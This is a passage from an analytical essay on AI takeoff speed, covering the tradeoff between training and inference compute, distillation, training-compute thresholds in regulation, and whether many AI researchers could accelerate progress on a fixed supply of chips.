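By contrast, only a few thousand people do research on frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories have about 10,000 employees in total, including many who aren't researchers. Seven million human-equivalent workers would be 700 per employee, and even the bottom of Epoch's interval, 400,000, would be 40 per employee. If OpenAI used only 6 per cent of its total compute to run AI researchers, as the company in *AI 2027* does, they would still amount to nearly a million human-equivalent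 workers. On these numbers, a laboratory has enough chips to multiply its research staff many times over before AI makes much difference to the world's labour supply.

But if a model lacks research taste, running a million copies won't supply it, and the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Epoch does suggest that if millions of copies learned from their work and shared what they had learned, AI might acquire missing skills much faster than a person could.

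Large numbers of researchers are also hard to organise, a difficulty that most models of an intelligence explosion leave out. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even after AI automates research, progress may depend on how well people or machines can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

Some work can't be divided at all because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a fraction $s$ of a project has to be done in order and the rest can be shared among $n$ workers who are each $v$ times as fast as a person. As a fraction of the time that one person would take, the project lasts

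$$\frac{1}{v}\left(s + \frac{1-s}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence. A million copies working at human speed would need just over 10 days, because adding workers doesn't shorten the sequential part. A single copy working at 50 times human speed would need two days. For such a project, one fast copy is more useful than a million slow ones, even though the million would count as far more labour by every method above.

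Faster copies save this much time only if the sequential work consists of thinking. If the next step depends on the result of a three-week training run, an AI researcher has to wait the three weeks just as a human would.

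## What happens to takeoff if capable models are expensive to run?

The number of AI workers that a set of chips can run depends on how much computation each task takes. If the first AI able to do a researcher's job needs a hundred times as much computation per task as forecasters expect, the same chips will do a hundredth of the expected work. This could happen because developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model use more computation on each answer. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of that extra computation recurs with every answer.

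Developers have relied more on longer answers since September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### How much inference replaces a larger training run?

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the exchange rate between the two before reasoning models existed. They studied several techniques, including searching through possible moves in a board game and generating many computer programs to find one that works. The rate depended heavily on the task:

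| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks, where many attempts can run in parallel | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The paper found the last kind of tradeoff only in programming problems and formal mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. For most other work, someone has to judge the answers, which soon costs more than generating them.

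Developers can also spend more on training to make each answer cheaper, by training a smaller model on more text than usual. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 10 to 100 times as much training compute could reduce inference compute about tenfold.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a rough rule for more recent systems in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

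$$\text{effective increase} = \text{increase in pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{increase in inference}$$

By this rule, ten times as much inference is equivalent to about five times as much pre-training. Eight months later, a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gave a range of three to ten times. Ord added that the gains often stop after inference has risen by a few orders of magnitude.

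In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives a newer estimate. He compared models that scored 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The better-trained models needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the better-trained one, but his token counts give only 14 times (about 1.2 orders of magnitude).

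Even 14 may be too high, because a larger model uses more computation per token. Under the usual rule for using training compute efficiently, a model trained with ten times as much compute should be about three times larger. The smaller model would then need only about 4.5 times as much computation as the larger one to reach the same score. Developers don't always follow that rule, and this is one score on one benchmark, so the rate remains very uncertain.

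### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI argues that using chips both to train and to run AI gives increasing returns, meaning that twice as many chips produce more than twice as much work. A developer with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of its AI. It can also train a better model, and each copy of that model gets more done with the same inference compute. A human workforce gains less from growing because nobody can train one person and then copy them.

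To see how large the effect is, let $f(T, I)$ be the output of a model trained with compute $T$ and run with compute $I$. Twice as many copies produce twice as much output, so $f(T, I) = g(T)\,I$ for some function $g$. Suppose also that cutting training compute by a factor of $x$ leaves output the same if inference compute rises by a factor of $x^c$. Setting $x$ equal to $T$ gives

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\, I\,T^c) = g(1)\, I\, T^c$$

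Doubling both $T$ and $I$ therefore multiplies output by $2^{1+c}$. Epoch thinks $c$ is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so output would increase fourfold. Ord's rule implies a $c$ of about 1.4 and a 5.4-fold increase. The adjusted figure of 4.5 times as much computation implies a $c$ of about 0.65 and a 3.2-fold increase. The returns are larger when inference is a poor substitute for training, because a better-trained model then saves more inference.

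Training and inference compute can replace each other only over a limited range, but that doesn't undermine the argument as long as developers increase both together. A more basic limit is that every task takes some minimum amount of computation. Once a model is close to that minimum, further training can't make its copies more productive. Epoch also leaves out falling prices, which could make the value of the extra work rise less than its quantity.

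Epoch then imagines an economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses them all for more AI. If $K$ is the number of chips and $q$ is the share used for training,

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (1-q)\,K\,T^c, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK$$

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that $K$ eventually grows in proportion to $T^{1+c}$. If $c$ is 1, $T$ and the growth rate of $K$ both rise 1.4-fold each time the number of chips doubles. Epoch's informal statement that $T$ doubles whenever $K$ does overstates the acceleration, but growth does keep speeding up. The example leaves out nearly everything that slows chip production. It assumes that chips never wear out and that AI workers need no factories or materials to make more.

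The increasing returns also depend on the developer being able to keep enlarging its training run. If it can't, doubling its chips only doubles the number of copies of the model it can run.

### Fewer copies on the first day

Ord considered what would happen if pre-training stayed at about the level of GPT-5 and new abilities came mostly from longer answers. He thought this plausible because larger pre-training runs seemed to bring only modest practical gains, perhaps because developers were running out of good text.

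If a model needs a hundred times as much inference per task, it can do only a hundredth as much work per day on the chips that trained it. Those chips can run either 1 per cent as many copies or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei expected copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

The first human-level systems might also cost more than the people they could replace. Under the older pattern, Ord expected such systems to be much cheaper than human workers as soon as they existed, so the economic loop could start immediately. Expensive systems would delay the loop, giving researchers time to study them and show them to governments before the systems changed society.

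The total cost of longer answers depends on how many answers a company needs. In the Forethought essay, Ord considers a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. He roughly estimates that the total cost of running it exceeds the cost of training it after 10 billion answers. At the 4 billion messages a day mentioned earlier, ChatGPT would send that many in two and a half days.

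For a service of that size, making answers ten times longer raises total compute use almost tenfold. A training run ten times larger raises it only about threefold, because the model becomes about three times larger. The comparison is reversed for a company that needs only a few very good answers, since it could spend trillions of tokens on a single question before its compute use approached that of training. Longer answers are therefore a more compute-efficient way to solve a few important problems than to create a workforce.

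This makes Ord's argument stronger against the economic account of takeoff than against the account based on AI research. A hundredth of the 7 million human-equivalent workers that Epoch estimated for OpenAI would be 70,000, which would hardly matter to the world economy but is several times the combined staff of the leading laboratories. A laboratory could also save the longest answers for its most important decisions, such as which large experiment to run. Villalobos and Atkinson similarly expected that companies might use more capable versions of their models to speed up their own research while selling cheaper versions to the public.

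Slow copies would be less useful, however, because running more of them doesn't speed up research that has to be done in sequence.

Expensive inference may also shift the dates of takeoff more than it changes the measured length. Davidson counts a task as readily automatable only if automating it would be profitable, and the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder has to work within a fixed share of a laboratory's compute. A system that is too expensive meets neither definition. If the cost of automating rose equally for every task, takeoff would start and end later. It would lengthen if the hardest tasks needed the most extra inference, which seems likely because they usually take the most steps.

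### How quickly does the cost fall?

Suppose the first AI that can do a certain job uses 100 times as much inference per task as an equally capable model that relied on more pre-training. By Ord's rule, the extra inference replaces 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the developer has avoided a training run about 25 times larger. But the developer can run only 1 per cent as many copies with the same inference compute.

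This disadvantage shrinks as AI gets cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disappears in

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, so their figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models use, which estimates based on the price per token miss.

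A lower price doesn't always mean that the same chips can do more work. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when competition reduces profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress by looking at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to cost, and then adjusting for cheaper hardware. What remained was about a threefold improvement a year. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, this is the most relevant figure:

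| Assumption | Annual improvement | Time to recover a hundredfold loss |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's fall in cost | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Better algorithms only, fixed stock of chips | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Better algorithms, with 2.2 times as many chips each year | 6.6-fold | 2.4 years |

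The fourth row matters most for a software intelligence explosion. A four-year delay is longer than Davidson's median for the entire takeoff. But the threefold rate comes from a period when people did most of the research, so the delay would be shorter if AI sped up work on making models cheaper.

The price of newly reached abilities may also fall faster than average. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. At the faster rate, the hundredfold loss would disappear in 16 months. Benchmark results may overstate this improvement, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than on other work.

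The best models keep getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2025. If the cost of running its best models rose even 3-fold a year, it could do fewer tasks with them each year, but many more with models as good as last year's.

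### Turning expensive answers into a cheaper model

A developer can use an expensive model to produce training material that teaches a new model to give equally good answers with less computation. This is called distillation, and it lets the developer cut running costs without waiting for prices to fall.

If Ord's model with a trillion parameters wrote 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, it would generate 10 trillion tokens to produce 100 million answers, as many as it was trained on. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model, so generating these answers would take about a third as much computation as the original training run. If a new model could learn to match these answers using only 1,000 tokens each, the developer could again run as many copies as before, and would have spent the computation for the long answers only once, as part of training.

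Developers already use distillation to make models cheaper. Ord raises the more dramatic possibility that they could repeat the process. The distilled model could think for longer and produce even better answers, the developer could train another model on those, and so on. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead. The combination played better than the network alone. After every 25,000 games the program played against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search, which made the next round of search stronger. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

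After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about as good as a human professional. Distillation had trained the network to choose moves quickly that would previously have required a lot of search. But the network still played far better with search, so even very successful distillation left some of the ability dependent on large amounts of compute during play.

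If this worked for language models, it would speed up takeoff instead of causing the delay described above. Extra inference would produce better models faster, perhaps with less time between rounds than between large pre-training runs, and the final models could be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

The self-training process that worked for Go may not work nearly as well for language models, because Go has exact rules and every game has a winner. A program can check a mathematical proof or test code, but a research plan is much harder to check. A model trained on its own bad judgements could get worse. Each round of training might also need a larger model or years of engineering. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have used the full process successfully on language models, which he thought should make people more doubtful about it.

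The conditions for this cycle have become more favourable. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were shrinking relative to the size that would make training cheapest, by about half every 15 months, so they can generate training material more cheaply. This doesn't show that laboratories are repeating the cycle, since they would also want small models for serving customers. Models probably can't shrink indefinitely, either. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and others suggesting that below a certain size, models can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data they get.

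### Did recent progress come from longer answers?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's view that reinforcement learning helps mainly because it teaches models to make good use of longer answers. If he is right, someone has to pay for those longer answers every time to get the benefit.

Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times as much inference raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second gain is about half as large, so matching the first would take two hundredfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

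Epoch AI agrees that the gains came largely with longer answers, but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the estimate relies on only a few data points. Better training methods can also change how much scores rise with compute. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in compute.

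Epoch also replies that answers can get shorter. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that is still a rate of fivefold per year.

Lifland went further than Epoch and said that a large majority of the relevant recent gains had not come from more inference. He pointed to METR's tests, in which GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take people about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached tasks of more than two hours. He argued that no practical amount of extra inference would have let GPT-4o do the longer tasks.

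The data from Gundlach and colleagues partly fit both views. The researchers measured how fast GPQA-Diamond scores rose over time, then measured it again with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. This roughly halved the rate of improvement among models that offered the best performance for their price, but made no difference among the seven models that had set new records. In mathematics and programming, higher spending explained much less of the improvement. These results are correlations, so they don't show that spending caused the improvement, and seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

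Epoch AI also reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models differ in both their training and the length of their answers, so we can't tell from this comparison which caused the faster rise.

Lifland's evidence seems to best explain what made the new abilities possible, because extra inference couldn't produce them without better training. But Ord could still be right about the cost. If GPT-5 needs many tokens to do a two-hour task, fewer copies can do such tasks at once, even if the ability came from training. For takeoff, the cost per completed task matters more than how much of the improvement came from training and how much from inference.

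### Rules based on training compute

Longer answers also make it harder to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. Regulators chose training compute because developers can estimate it in advance and it used to be a reasonable guide to a model's abilities.

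In the Forethought essay, Ord warned that more inference could "break this entire approach". Someone could run a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP using 10,000 times as much inference and get roughly the performance of one trained with $10^{27}$. That would be too expensive for most purposes, but someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might need only a few very good answers.

By October he thought that thresholds were still useful, though inference complicated them. Models with more training also benefit from longer answers, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. He suggested that regulators test models with large inference budgets, or set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. The European code of practice for these models already requires developers to take inference into account.

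Ruiloba Portilla defends thresholds more firmly. He found that longer answers brought diminishing returns for models from every period he studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He wrote his analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the analysis doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

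He also compared two models that OpenAI had released together, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. The smaller one gained more on some easier tests. On the difficult tasks that worry regulators most, extra inference may therefore be least able to replace training.

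However, his data cover only single attempts at each benchmark. They leave out generating many answers and keeping the best, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found by far the largest savings in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this gap. His results suggest that running a small model for longer on each problem isn't enough to make it match a frontier model, but they don't rule this out for problems whose answers a computer can check.

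Ord considers iterated distillation a harder problem for thresholds, since it could produce a much better model of about the same size. The AI Act counts inference used in training towards its threshold, but Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. Before then, a laboratory could keep improving the model and using it for research without regulators or the public knowing how capable it had become. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their internal systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

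## Can more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of chips?

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers gains a million AI researchers who are just as good, but no extra chips for experiments. If its algorithms then improved hundreds of times faster, takeoff could happen entirely on chips the laboratory already has. If they improved only twice as fast, most of the AI researchers would be waiting for results, and the pace of takeoff would depend on how quickly factories could make more chips. The accounts of takeoff probably differ most on how much the extra researchers would speed up progress.

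### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson's argument depends on the return to research, $r$, which has to exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up. Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast a field's algorithms improved with how fast its research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, where the training needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch put $r$ at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

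Other fields give very different values of $r$. Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the data that game-playing systems need and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an $r$ of about 4, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

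Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort on language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their estimate of $r$ as 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 3.2. Ho and Whitfill distrust such figures. Papers on language don't include work borrowed from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which today's language models use but which came largely from computer vision. If effort in the wider field grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true $r$ would be higher. They also had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

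Eth and Davidson put $r$ at roughly 1 to 4 in recent conditions, and at 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
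| Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools improve models further | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get to work at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They then assume that $r$ could be three times higher or lower, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60 per cent chance that it exceeds 1. The starting point is the only figure in the table that comes directly from a measurement of $r$. The two upward adjustments nearly triple it, and the three downward ones more than cancel that increase, so a modest change to any step could move the result across 1.

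In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. If $r$ is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. All five doublings together still improve software 32-fold in ten months. If $r$ is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

To estimate how fast progress would be at the start, Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the laboratory 900 times as much labour. In their simple economic model, making the researchers 30 times faster multiplies the pace of software progress by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The combined effect is to make progress 15 times as fast. Surveys of researchers gave figures from 10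 to 28, and Davidson and Houlden settled on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

How long the acceleration could last depends on how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to do all AI research could become between a million and $10^{16}$ times as efficient before reaching a limit. They lower $r$ steadily as software approaches that limit, so every explosion in their model eventually slows down.

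They conclude that a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, with a probability of about 60 per cent. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into that time at about 20 per cent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. These figures assume the recent overall rate of progress, and they attribute half of that progress to growing compute. To match three years of overall progress in one year through software alone, software would therefore have to improve as much as it usually does in six.

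A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected on LessWrong that half of the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the exact numbers. Their caution seems right, because the model is useful for working out what follows if $r$ is slightly above 1, but it is only weak evidence that $r$ is above 1.

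### A thousand times the labour

The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. AI researchers can propose a million changes to a training method, but if they have only enough chips to test a hundred, the rest are of little use until someone tests them.

Economists represent this with a formula that combines the two inputs, labour $L$ and experimental compute $C$, into research effort $R$:

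$$R = \left[\gamma\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ measures how important compute is. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $R = C^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

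Set both inputs to 1 at the start, give them equal weight, and multiply labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If they are substitutes with $\sigma = 2$,

$$R = \left[\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1000}\right]^{2} \approx 266$$

If they are complements with $\sigma = 0.5$,

$$R = \left[\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{1000}\right]^{-1} \approx 2$$

The same million AI researchers therefore multiply research effort by 266 in one case and by 2 in the other. With complements, nearly all of the gain comes from the first few extra researchers:

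| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.87 (mild complements) | 2.9 times | 13 times | 103 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The third row uses the AI Futures Model's setting for how coding labour and experiments combine. At this setting, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research, but it is high enough to allow a very fast takeoff. Showing that labour and experiments are complements therefore doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff, because an elasticity of substitution slightly below 1 gives a much higher limit than one near zero.

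Self-sustaining acceleration has to meet a stricter condition. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive it for different values of $\sigma$, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the supply of chips is fixed. If $\sigma$ is above 1, research effort eventually depends almost entirely on labour, so the usual condition applies and $r$ must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's weight, $1-\gamma$, must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits research effort, so acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Progress would then speed up even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

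Davidson and Houlden assume that $\sigma$ is 1. Ho and Whitfill show that the result then depends heavily on the weight given to compute. They reason that in a competitive market this weight should equal compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. That leaves labour with a weight of one third, so they would divide estimates of $r$ by about three. Even their estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.6.

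Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut, from 4 to 3. A threefold cut, with nothing else in their table changed, would have given a final value of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. They chose the smaller cut because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't do many more such experiments than before. If the number of useful experiments hardly grew in the past, most past progress came from researchers, and a halt in the growth of compute would slow progress less.

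### Do better algorithms provide more experiments?

A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can run more experiments if its algorithms become more efficient. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-3, the laboratory can do twice as many experiments with models of that quality. Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms so efficient that every researcher could train such a model on a laptop.

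If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for all useful experiments in this way, the bottleneck would disappear. If algorithmic efficiency $A$ doubled, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to the formula would double, so research effort would double too, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration would again be that $r$ exceeds 1.

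The argument fails if researchers need experiments close in size to the best model's training run. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of such experiments a laboratory can run as its research compute divided by its training compute. Better algorithms raise the effective amount of both by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. A laboratory that gives research a third as much compute as training can run only a third of a full-size experiment, however good its algorithms become. Its AI researchers could repeat last year's experiments with very little compute, but they would still lack the chips to test their ideas at this year's scale.

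### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can replace staff with compute will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If compute per employee rises by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, $\sigma$ is above 1.

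They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and wages from financial statements where available, or otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

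They analysed the data in two ways:

| What the laboratory combines with labour | Estimate of $\sigma$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

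The estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Laboratories bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose even as it got cheaper, so it looks like a substitute for labour. But the leading models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. On that measure, laboratories spent a larger share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't easily replace it.

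Both estimates have serious weaknesses. If the version with raw compute were right, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't change the answer, but it does so completely. In one check, Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58.

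The version with near-frontier experiments depends heavily on the assumption that research always used a third as much compute as training, which amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The result also makes it hard to explain why the laboratories hired many more people during these years, since extra staff would have been useless without extra experiments.

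In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. Better records from the same laboratories might not settle the question, because compute per employee rose throughout the period. An explosion on fixed chips would cut compute per researcher a thousandfold, which no laboratory in the data had tried.

### Getting more from each experiment

Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could help a laboratory short of chips learn more from the same computation. They could find bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising ideas, stop each run as soon as the result is clear, and spend more effort analysing each result and comparing it with earlier ones. Human researchers do all of this too, but they have limited time, while a laboratory with a million AI researchers could assign a whole team to every experiment.

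Smaller experiments would save even more compute. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If this worked for most research questions, a laboratory could run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. It could also focus on prompts, fine-tuning and the software around a model, which need much less compute to test.

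These savings help a great deal even when labour and experiments are complements. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$, a thousand times as much labour only doubled research effort. If the AI researchers also made each experiment ten times as informative, research effort would rise about twentyfold:

$$R = \left[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{1000}\right]^{-1} \approx 20$$

But a single such improvement raises the limit only once. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small experiments, and find that as long as this factor stays fixed, its size doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. A one-off gain could still make takeoff much faster for a while, which may matter more to people living through it than whether the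 acceleration continues forever.

Researchers who have worked with limited compute seem fairly optimistic about how well they could do with fewer chips. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for *AI 2027* in which AI researchers thought they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This implies that a 1 per cent cut in compute slows progress by about 0.22 per cent. Ho and Whitfill's figure, based on spending, is 0.67 per cent if progress is proportional to research effort, which would make progress almost 80 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute. The interviewees may be too optimistic, because a researcher who imagines having fewer chips can still count on learning from colleagues and competitors who have more. Spending shares reflect how much an additional chip was worth to companies that could buy more, so they are weak evidence of how those companies would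 adapt if they couldn't.

Training each new system takes months, which also slows progress. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third as long while using ten times as much effective compute. They expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some software progress goes into faster training, and their broad conclusions didn't change.

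### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips could slow AI researchers down even if they found ways around the shortage of experiments, because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. As described earlier, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows as training runs get larger. Some of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore be a result of growing compute.

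In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining changes contributed a factor of only 2.6 over those eleven years. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for annual efficiency gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

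The choice of rate largely determines $r$. Tadepalli estimates that research labour at leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of labour (both in logarithms) gives:

| Measure of progress in algorithms | Improvement per year | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model of fixed performance | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
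| Compute needed to train a language model of fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training efficiency at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last row is too pessimistic for a laboratory with a fixed but very large stock of chips. If its AI researchers discovered something as useful as the transformer, they could benefit at once, because they would already be working at a scale where it helps. They would still miss the further gains from applying existing ideas in ever larger runs, and they might run out of ideas suited to that one scale. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale as they reached it, which a laboratory with fixed chips couldn't do.

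Davidson and Houlden allow for this when they reduce $r$ from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on an OpenAI study of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on images. In that study, efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch's analysis. The difference between 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold a year for language models would justify a somewhat larger reduction, which would bring their final estimate just below 1.

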